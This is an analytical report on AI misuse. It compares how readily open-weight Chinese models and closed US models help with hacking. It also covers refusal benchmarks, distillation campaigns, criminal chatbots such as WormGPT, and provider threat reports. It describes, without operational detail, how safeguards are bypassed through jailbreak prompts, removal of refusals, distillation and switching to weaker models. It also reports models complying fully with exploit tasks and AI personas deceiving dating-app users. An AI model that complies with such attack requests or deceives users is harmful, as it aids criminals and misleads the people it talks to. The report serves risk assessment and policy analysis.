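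By April 2026 DeepSeek had a new model, V4 Pro, which CAISI placed about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had largely eliminated its cost disadvantage. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

A Chinese model with a lag of eight months performs roughly as well overall as the best American models did eight months earlier. The lag's effect on misuse depends on the task. The Chinese model can probably do anything harmful that American models could already do two years ago, so the lag offers no protection there. But if American models gained a harmful ability only last month, the lag may keep that ability out of open-weight models for a while.

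An average lag can also hide larger gaps on particular tasks. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal cyber evaluations. AISI later found narrower gaps, but cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the most recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also observed that the gap was larger on its cyber ranges than on narrow cyber tasks (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). One would expect this if small weaknesses add up over a long attack.

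In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. One of their tests was ExploitBench, which, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains, starts from a known vulnerability (a flaw in software). The model has to develop a complete exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores:

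- 76.2% for leading American models
- 32.2% for Kimi K3
- 24.4% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, and the gap was wider at the top of the scale. TechInformed reports that on 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never reached the point where an attacker can run any code they like, while the strongest comparison models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 did once complete a simulated attack on a company network, but this doesn't show how reliably it could attack real companies.

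The safeguards also differed. CAISI and AISI tested the American models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not block the work, and The Decoder reports that the model helped with both exploits and network attacks without refusing.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so it has an interest in how American products compare with Chinese ones. A British institute also took part in testing Kimi K3, which makes those results easier to trust. Some of them may understate the model's abilities, because the way it was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run.

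Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the public version of ExploitBench. That version can therefore no longer show whether a later model is better.

On 8 December 2026, AISI announced that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it or work around any safeguards. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

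This result came less than five months after the July assessment, in which Kimi K3 clearly trailed. Models do differ, but a difference in ability may protect people only briefly.

### How refusal benchmarks score a model

Hacking tests measure ability, while other benchmarks measure how often a model answers harmful requests improperly. One of these, AILuminate from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers general-purpose chat systems.

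In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, testers send a system a set of prompts, and specialised evaluator models judge which answers violate a written standard. The share of violations determines a grade of Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent, both overall and for each type of hazard.

The MLCommons safety benchmark covers twelve categories of hazard, with more than 24,000 prompts in each language. MLCommons publishes half the prompts for practice and keeps the rest private for the official test, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

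MLCommons grades a system Excellent if at least 99.9% of its answers are safe, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). A system is graded Poor if it gives harmful answers at least three times as often as a reference based on two fairly small open models that had done well on the test. Most grades are therefore relative to this reference, and a Good rating does not mean that a system's remaining failures are harmless.

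The top grade, Excellent, allows at most 12 harmful answers on 12,000 private prompts. If the prompts were spread evenly over the categories, each would have 1,000, and a system could give only one harmful answer in a category and still get Excellent there. A single evaluator error could then change the grade. MLCommons lists noise from automatic evaluation and the endless number of possible prompts among the benchmark's limits.

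A model can also get a high grade and still pose a serious misuse risk. The benchmark grades answers one at a time, so it cannot detect misuse that is visible only in the pattern of requests, such as the fraudster's payment reminders.

Safeguards may react to a first request but fail if the user persists. All four platforms' safeguards reacted in GAO's test, and a benchmark might well have recorded some of those first responses as safe, but GAO got its plans by continuing to prompt. MLCommons has a second benchmark for attempts to get around safeguards, and a buyer who looks only at the main safety grade would miss its results.

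The grade also depends on what the testers evaluate. OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* notes that the benchmark can test either a bare model or a whole system with filters and other safeguards. A good result for a provider's service may depend heavily on filters that do not come with a downloaded copy of the model.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committee wants the United States to build its own alternative to these models, so it has a stake in the comparison. The concern applies to models from any country, since a benchmark can only reveal problems that its prompts trigger.

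AILuminate's most important gap for comparing misuse risks is that it does not measure ability. It counts how many answers break the rules, but not how much a threat actor could achieve with them. A weak model that readily gives useless hacking advice may score worse than a strong one that usually refuses but occasionally gives advice that works.

### Combining ability with compliance

In a hypothetical example, model A complies with 10% of harmful requests and model B with 90%, so A looks far safer on a refusal benchmark.

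Suppose a threat actor makes one request for help with an easy task, such as writing a scam email. Both models are good enough that the task succeeds 95% of the time once they comply. On a hard task, such as breaking into a well-defended network, A succeeds 60% of the time once it complies and B only 2%. The chance of success is then the compliance rate multiplied by the success rate:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
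|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% × 95% = 9.5% | 90% × 95% = 85.5% |
| Hard | 10% × 60% = 6% | 90% × 2% = 1.8% |

Which model is riskier depends on the task. B is nine times as risky as A for the easy task, but A is more than three times as risky as B for the hard one, even though A refuses nine requests out of ten.

B is nine times as likely as A to comply, so A becomes the riskier model once it is more than nine times as likely as B to succeed at a task. On the hard task, A is thirty times as likely to succeed.

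The example assumes a single request, which makes model A look safer than it would be against a persistent threat actor. Suppose the threat actor can ask ten times, and each request has the same independent chance of getting past the safeguards. A then complies at least once with a probability of about 65%, and B almost certainly does. If the threat actor attempts the task once after getting help, the overall chance of success on the easy task is about 62% with A and 95% with B. On the hard task, it is about 39% with A and 2% with B. Repeated requests remove most of A's advantage in safeguards but do not make B more capable.

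Real requests are not independent. The provider of A may ban an account after the third refusal, which would make misuse harder, or the threat actor may learn from each refusal, which would make it easier. GAO's experience suggests that a determined user can often get past the safeguards, at least on services as they were in spring 2026.

The same calculation applies, very roughly, to the July tests of Kimi K3. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and its safeguards blocked nothing, so its compliance was effectively 100%. The leading American models scored 76.2% with safeguards off. They would match Kimi K3 if their public versions complied about 42% of the time, since 42% of 76.2 is about 32. Below that rate, Kimi K3 would be riskier on the benchmark as a whole. But Kimi K3 never succeeded at the hardest part, running code of its choice, so the American models would be riskier there at any compliance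 rate above zero. The scores measure partial progress on a benchmark, so none of these results is the probability that a real attack would succeed.

This trade-off disappears on the ranges where Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5. When two models are equally able, the more compliant one is riskier, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did everything AISI asked. Anthropic's restrictions can still make Mythos 5 less risky, but they cannot stop someone with the hardware to run Kimi K3.1 Pro from getting that level of hacking ability.

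## Open-weight models, copies and criminal services

If a closed model proves too helpful to hackers, its provider can tighten the filters, ban accounts or take the model offline the same day. Moonshot AI can do all of this for the copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers, but it can do nothing about the copies that other people have downloaded.

### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

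According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer of a closed model can detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, control who has access, and withdraw the model. All of these measures depend on controlling the computers that run the model. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider can read their requests or ban their accounts. The developer also cannot recall the files, so the risk from a dangerous model is permanent.

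A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, because training stores them in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned. But anyone who has the parameters can change them, and UK AISI notes that it is often easy to reverse refusal training this way.

Some models' safeguards are easy to bypass even before anyone changes the parameters. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic researchers of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, but the finding is plausible because CAISI and AISI had seen much the same in Kimi K3.

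Some use of open-weight models can still be monitored. The largest models need server hardware that few people own, so many users go through a hosting company, which can read requests and close accounts like any other provider. However, a banned user can move to another host, or rent a server and run the model there. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

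Open-weight models can also be cheap to run, which could lead to more attempts at misuse. UK AISI compared the cost of running two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, these tasks cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released five months later.

Many people want open-weight models for the same features that hinder monitoring. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and a business can build on a model that no provider can change or discontinue. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. The developer cannot withhold the same privacy from a fraudster who downloads the model.

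### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag behind closed models as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index of general ability.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by about three months on average. In May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported an average lag of four months since January, a difference in ability similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's latest estimate for hacking is longer, at six to seven months. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, based it on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on their index.

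| Source | Ability | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The 93-day lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

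Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to what a model can do on an unfamiliar task. Epoch's estimate of the lag in hacking may already be too long, because it predates AISI's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges.

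UK AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have something similar without safeguards. A few months may not be enough. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each.

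### Distillation

A developer can catch up through distillation, which involves sending many requests to a strong "teacher" model, saving the answers, and training a "student" model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distil their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that Google sells tools for distillation but forbids customers to distil its Gemini models without permission.

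Distillation trains a new model on the text of another model's answers, which can pass on the original's abilities without its safeguards. Classifiers, identity checks and account bans are part of the provider's service, so the new model doesn't inherit them. It might learn to refuse some requests if the saved answers include refusals, but whoever trains it can leave those out.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's own finding that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied answers contained little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning ability, which the distilled model acquires and can apply to almost any task. If that is right, a provider cannot prevent this by blocking only dangerous questions.

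Anthropic calls distillation illicit when it is covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale. In the same September 2026 report, it accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude in this way since February, and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that the campaigns by Alibaba and Moonshot lasted from the start of May to the end of July.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
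|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The totals also include uses of Claude other than collecting material for copying. Alibaba's operators used Claude to help with research and to build systems for developing models. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers believing they came from Kimi. Of the two companies without totals, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations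 with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to collect such records itself.

Zhipu's campaign shows how safeguards on one model can displace misuse to others. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model. When Fable's safeguards hindered this, Zhipu employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

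There is little on record from the accused companies. In June, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported an earlier accusation by Anthropic that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported that Alibaba had not yet answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. SenseTime was among the companies that Anthropic accused three months later.

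Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's figures, because they come from its own records and only Anthropic traced the accounts to particular companies. Google's reports support the claim that such campaigns happen. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and it also reports attempts by companies and researchers around the world.

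It is harder to establish how much Chinese models depend on distillation. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. In July, however, researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had said that evidence for such claims about Kimi K3 was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic's later figures are evidence that Moonshot collected a great deal of material, but they don't measure how much worse Kimi would be without it.

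### Criminal chatbots

Some criminals buy access to chatbots that sellers advertise as free of restrictions. The best known, WormGPT, went on sale on hacking forums in mid-2023. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. The seller closed the service that August after heavy press coverage, and others soon reused the name.

Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of this market in *Malla*, a name they coined for malicious services built on language models. They examined 212 of these services. Only 14 were sold on underground markets, and the other 198 were projects on public platforms where anyone can set up a customised chatbot. They identified just eight language models behind all 212. Some were commercial models, including several of OpenAI's, and others were open-weight models with their refusals removed.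 They also collected 182 prompts that the sellers used to get around the safeguards of commercial models. They estimated that WormGPT earned more than $28,000 in two months, a substantial income for one seller but little evidence of a large industry.

Later services followed the same pattern. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two new chatbots sold as WormGPT and found that one ran on xAI's commercial model Grok and the other on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, which its seller presented as an independent model, relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed.

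The sinister brand names are therefore a poor guide to what these chatbots can do. A service that resells Grok is no more capable than Grok. It adds risk mainly because buyers do not need to know how to get past the safeguards, which could increase the number of attempts at misuse.

How a criminal service can be monitored depends heavily on the model it uses. If the seller passes buyers' requests to a commercial API, the provider can cut off all the buyers at once by closing the seller's account. No provider can do this when the seller runs an open-weight model on a private server, so investigators have to find the server, the payments or the seller.

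### Measuring the marginal risk of open release

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. Phishing is a useful test case because it is common and models are good at it.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies who would attack whom, and how. Here, a fraudster uses an open-weight model to write personal emails to people in companies' finance departments, hoping that they will pay a false invoice.
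2. **Estimate the existing risk.** This is the harm that would occur without open-weight models. Phishing was widespread before language models, and fraudsters can also use closed ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports, for instance, that an Iranian state-backed group used Gemini to work out credible pretexts for approaching its targets.
3. **Examine the existing defences.** Companies have spam filters, checks on the sender's address, browser warnings and second login steps. Some also require staff to phone a supplier before changing its bank details. Most of these work regardless of who or what wrote the email.
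4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The best evidence would compare fraudsters who use an open-weight model with similar ones who use the next best tool, and count victims or money lost. Patel and Sattler's experiments with GPT-3 did not measure this.
5. **Consider how easily people can defend against the added risk.** Fluent emails deprive readers of a familiar clue, bad grammar. A false sender address or a new bank account is just as suspicious as before, so defenders can mostly strengthen the measures they already have.
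6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis so far assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If a cheap, unmonitored model lets one fraudster hold long conversations with thousands of people, that assumption fails.

On this analysis, open release adds little to the risk from a single phishing email. The main uncertainty is the volume of emails, which a study of email quality would not resolve.

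In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier research on several kinds of misuse and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open-weight models. They also thought the framework explained some of the disagreement between experts, who had often examined different steps of it. For example, an expert who shows that a model writes excellent phishing emails is describing the threat, and can be right even if another correctly replies that spam filters exist, which is a point about defences.

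### Whether the answer changes as models improve

People who see little proven danger in open release can point out that closed models are a poor standard of safety. GAO got usable attack plans from all four closed platforms it tested, and sellers of criminal chatbots have resold commercial models. If criminals can get past closed models' safeguards, removing open-weight models would achieve less than it seems.

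Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Fasano and colleagues criticise the release of GLM-5.3 but accept that its hacking capabilities can help people secure their systems. A country that restricted its own developers would still face models from elsewhere.

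Marginal risk depends on the task, so a low figure for phishing is weak evidence of a low figure for hacking. When an open-weight model can carry out an attack that no other tool available to criminals can, the added risk may be large. In 2024 this scenario was mostly a forecast, but AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest it is now closer to being true.

Critics of open release also doubt that defenders benefit as much as attackers. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. This argument is stronger because a release is permanent. If a government waits for proof that a model has caused serious harm, it will be too late to withdraw the model.

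The risk an open-weight model adds also depends on when it is released. The first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of ability may add a lot of risk, but a second model at the same level adds little, because the first is still available. Every later developer can therefore argue that other available models already have the same abilities.

Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that restricting access to closed models with strong hacking abilities no longer achieves much because open-weight models are catching up, but this underrates the value of a delay. Fasano and colleagues report that while Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The figure comes from Anthropic and counts flaws found, not flaws fixed. But if defenders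 fixed a flaw in those months, later open-weight models cannot exploit it on updated systems.

The argument that open release adds little risk is still the stronger one for phishing. For hacking, the critics' argument has become much stronger since mid-2026, although it rests mostly on tests and much less on known victims. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports one early sign from outside the laboratory, an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which researchers found open-source AI agents.

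### From monitoring to encouragement in US policy

The US government considered the question in 2024, when the evidence was thinner. In his executive order on AI, President Biden had asked for advice on open-weight models, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, responded that July with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out later. It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks, assess it regularly, and prepare to act if the risks grew.

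President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, went beyond NTIA's neutral position and made it federal policy to encourage open-weight AI. CAISI nevertheless does some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted, by testing leading open-weight models. It judged, for example, that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

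No formal process links such a finding to a decision about releasing a model. The White House has introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain frontier models, but according to The Next Web, it covers closed models and reportedly not open ones so far. Unlike closed models, open models cannot be withdrawn once their weights are released.

Congress has started to look at how open-weight models are used, as well as how they are released. The House Homeland Security Committee found in November 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. Its recommendations include finding out where these models are running, sharing more information about threats, and penalising illicit distillation.

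## Which models threat actors use

The use of open-weight models is hard to track, but providers can monitor their own services. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports that describe accounts they have banned and what the people behind them were doing. All three have found threat actors using AI for many of the same harmful purposes, so misuse is not confined to one product, though it is much harder to tell how much occurs on each.

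### The misuse that three providers report

The table below draws on three OpenAI reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), where PRC stands for the People's Republic of China. It also draws on Anthropic's September 2026 report and on reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group published between February and November 2026. Google combines what it sees on Gemini with its own research and with break-in investigations by Mandiant, its security company, so some of its cases involve other companies' models.

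| Kind of misuse | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and malware | Three groups developing malware and related tools | Break-ins by spies, criminals and activists | Searches for software flaws, malware, theft of login details |
| Scams and phishing | Fake dating agency, law firms and investment firms; phishing emails | Network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps; phishing by spies | Phishing |
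| Influence operations | Campaigns from China and Russia, among others | Nine campaigns by governments, political groups and firms for hire | Disinformation campaigns |
| Surveillance | Proposals and designs for monitoring systems | Working surveillance tools and files on dissidents | – |
| Conventional weapons | – | Six cases, including guidance software for rockets | – |
| Biology with possible weapons use | – | Five cases | – |
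| Distillation | – | Campaigns by seven Chinese companies | Attempts to copy Gemini |

A dash means only that a company did not highlight that kind of misuse in these reports. For instance, Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025.

The three companies' accounts of misuse overlap most on hacking, phishing and influence operations. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* links the activity in Google's May report to criminals and to state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia. The other two companies describe users from some of the same countries. This overlap is consistent with general-purpose models sharing most kinds of misuse.

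The gaps in the table are less informative, because they partly reflect what each company chose to publish. OpenAI's February 2026 report has no section on hacking, although the October 2025 one described three cases. This omission does not show that hackers stopped using ChatGPT. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own platform, so its five cases are poor evidence that such work happens mainly on Claude.

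### Why counting cases does not rank the models

Each provider sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can sometimes see people plan an influence campaign and write its material, but cannot follow the campaign once the posts appear elsewhere. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider sees even the planning. Suppose 50 gangs use commercial chatbots and another 50 run downloaded models. If providers catch ten of the first 50, the public record will contain ten cases, all of them on commercial chatbots.

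Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. OpenAI called its October 2025 findings on users linked to the Chinese government a "limited snapshot".

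The people who get caught may be unusually careless. OpenAI banned a scam network, probably in Cambodia, where some workers had identified themselves to ChatGPT. One gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. A fraudster who only asks for translations of bland messages is harder to detect.

Much of what providers know about the results of misuse comes from the offenders themselves. OpenAI thinks the Cambodian network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers typed, and it could not check their figures. People who report to a boss or sell a service have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic's report describes a Turkish company's dashboard for a network of fake accounts in Malaysia. The dashboard showed millions of views for one official's account, but the company's own software produced that number.

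Outside researchers sometimes correct such claims. In 2024 OpenAI rated a Russian operation called Stop News as fairly far-reaching, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had used technical flaws to add their articles to the sites. OpenAI then revised its rating.

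The reports are therefore good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen on particular models, but they provide little information about how common each kind is. A company that investigates more may publish a longer report even if its models are not misused more.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

One case in OpenAI's February 2026 report follows a threat actor past a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who is now prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user suggested six lines of attack:

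- post and spread negative comments about Takaichi
- criticise her position on immigration, with fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents complaining to politicians
- stir up complaints about the cost of living, through fake accounts and local internet users
- accuse her of far-right leanings
- direct anger at American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

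ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing for a while. At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign against Takaichi that was already running. The campaign described in the report included five of the plan's six elements, all except Inner Mongolia. The user wrote that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and had launched a set of hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

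OpenAI searched for this hashtag and found small numbers of posts from late October on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. The posts included cartoons that tied Takaichi to the far right or complained about American tariffs. In November, accounts posted the same cartoons with a slightly different hashtag in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel used both hashtags for the same video, which suggested to OpenAI that the operators had corrected their wording.

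Hardly anyone saw the material. By 28 November, none of the videos about Takaichi on that channel had more than four views. Posts on X and Pixiv typically got no reaction, and the most viewed cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably missed part of the campaign, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days.

The user's reports also described operators running AI models, especially Chinese ones, on their own computers. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a model that recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The claim concerned the province's covert operations in general, so it does not show that DeepSeek or Qwen helped with the campaign against Takaichi. OpenAI could say only that the posts it found did not seem to come from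 its own models.

### What the refusal achieved

The Takaichi case is probably an example of displacement, though the operators may not have needed another model or tool to replace ChatGPT. The user had already worked out the main lines of the campaign before asking ChatGPT, and people could have filled in the rest.

ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but the campaign was under way about two weeks later. No one knows whether ChatGPT's help would have made it faster or better.

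The refusal does not explain the tiny audience either. In June 2026, OpenAI described two other campaigns, probably from China, whose operators did get ChatGPT to write comments and produce images. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Most of their posts also got little or no visible reaction.

Reach seems to depend much more on who posts a message than on which model generated it. In another case from OpenAI's February report, a user linked to the Russian media network Rybar generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six accounts each posted one of them. The most viewed tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while the least viewed, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57.

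The clearest benefit of the case was that it gave OpenAI a rare view of the work behind other operations, because the user kept asking ChatGPT to edit reports on them. According to the user, the province had 300 people doing such work. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts by the unit on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (about 0.3%) had over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could match some of the user's other claims to real accounts and websites. It would have seen none of these reports if the user had edited them with a local model.

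### When displacement reduces harm

How much a refusal achieves depends on what the threat actor uses instead. A refusal does little more than inconvenience someone who has an equally good replacement, but it can prevent harm when the replacement is much worse, even though the person carries on. Two of Anthropic's biology cases show the difference. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists involved meant harm, but their work could have helped someone who did.

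In one case, a researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class. Anthropic judged that the researcher got limited help, mostly with data analysis, study design and writing, and that its more capable models could have given substantially more.

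The other case involved a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to several companies' models. Its developer had it use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and later sent biology requests straight to more permissive models. Users could still reach Claude, which helped edit write-ups of research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. But another company's safeguards now determined whether they got help with requests that Claude would refuse.

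Zhipu similarly switched from Fable to models with weaker safeguards during its attempt to copy hacking skills. In both cases, one provider's stricter rules moved some of the misuse to its competitors' models. Providers therefore have a reason to warn each other, and Anthropic says it shared its findings on the biology platform with the affected companies.

### One operation, several models

By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding threat actors who combined different models. They may do this because the models have different strengths, rather than because one of them refused a request.

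The operators of Stop News, for example, used ChatGPT to write scripts for short propaganda videos. They split some scripts into two-sentence pieces, asked ChatGPT to describe a suitable scene for each, and apparently gave the descriptions to another company's video model. The videos' AI-generated newsreader did not seem to come from OpenAI's models either. OpenAI could not tell which services the operators had used.

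In another case, Chinese-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and to fix their code. They also asked it how DeepSeek could help them automate more of the work, such as finding targets and writing to each of them. OpenAI does not know whether they went ahead. A third case could be identified only by combining two companies' findings. In 2024, OpenAI banned the people behind an influence operation it called A2Z, and the next year Anthropic exposed an operation linked to the same actor.

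In Anthropic's dating-app case, a Chinese app studio divided the work among Claude, two other models and paid workers. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but about three in four of the profiles users saw were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude ran more than 4,700 of these personas, which exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio paid people for tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for these workers to choose from, and an image model made profile pictures.

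Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and told the other companies. A ban like this removes one component of an operation, and its effect depends on how easily the threat actor can replace that component. Many chat models can hold a flirtatious conversation, so the studio could probably replace Claude if it could get access to another model.

In a case from Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant planned from the start for the platform to run without Claude, and it uses a local model to write a file on any phone number. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's work with Claude but did not affect the platform, which was already running on the intelligence service's own computers.

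These cases make it hard to assign an operation to a single model. They also show that threat actors do not always choose models from their own country. The operators of the two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach an American chatbot that is not available in China. They could have used Chinese models, and OpenAI does not know why they didn't. OpenAI's cases cannot show how common this choice is, because the company would not have seen operators who used only Qwen or DeepSeek.

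### Misuse without the strongest models

In Anthropic's September 2026 cases, threat actors used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of distillation, involved Fable or the Mythos models, which are the company's strongest.

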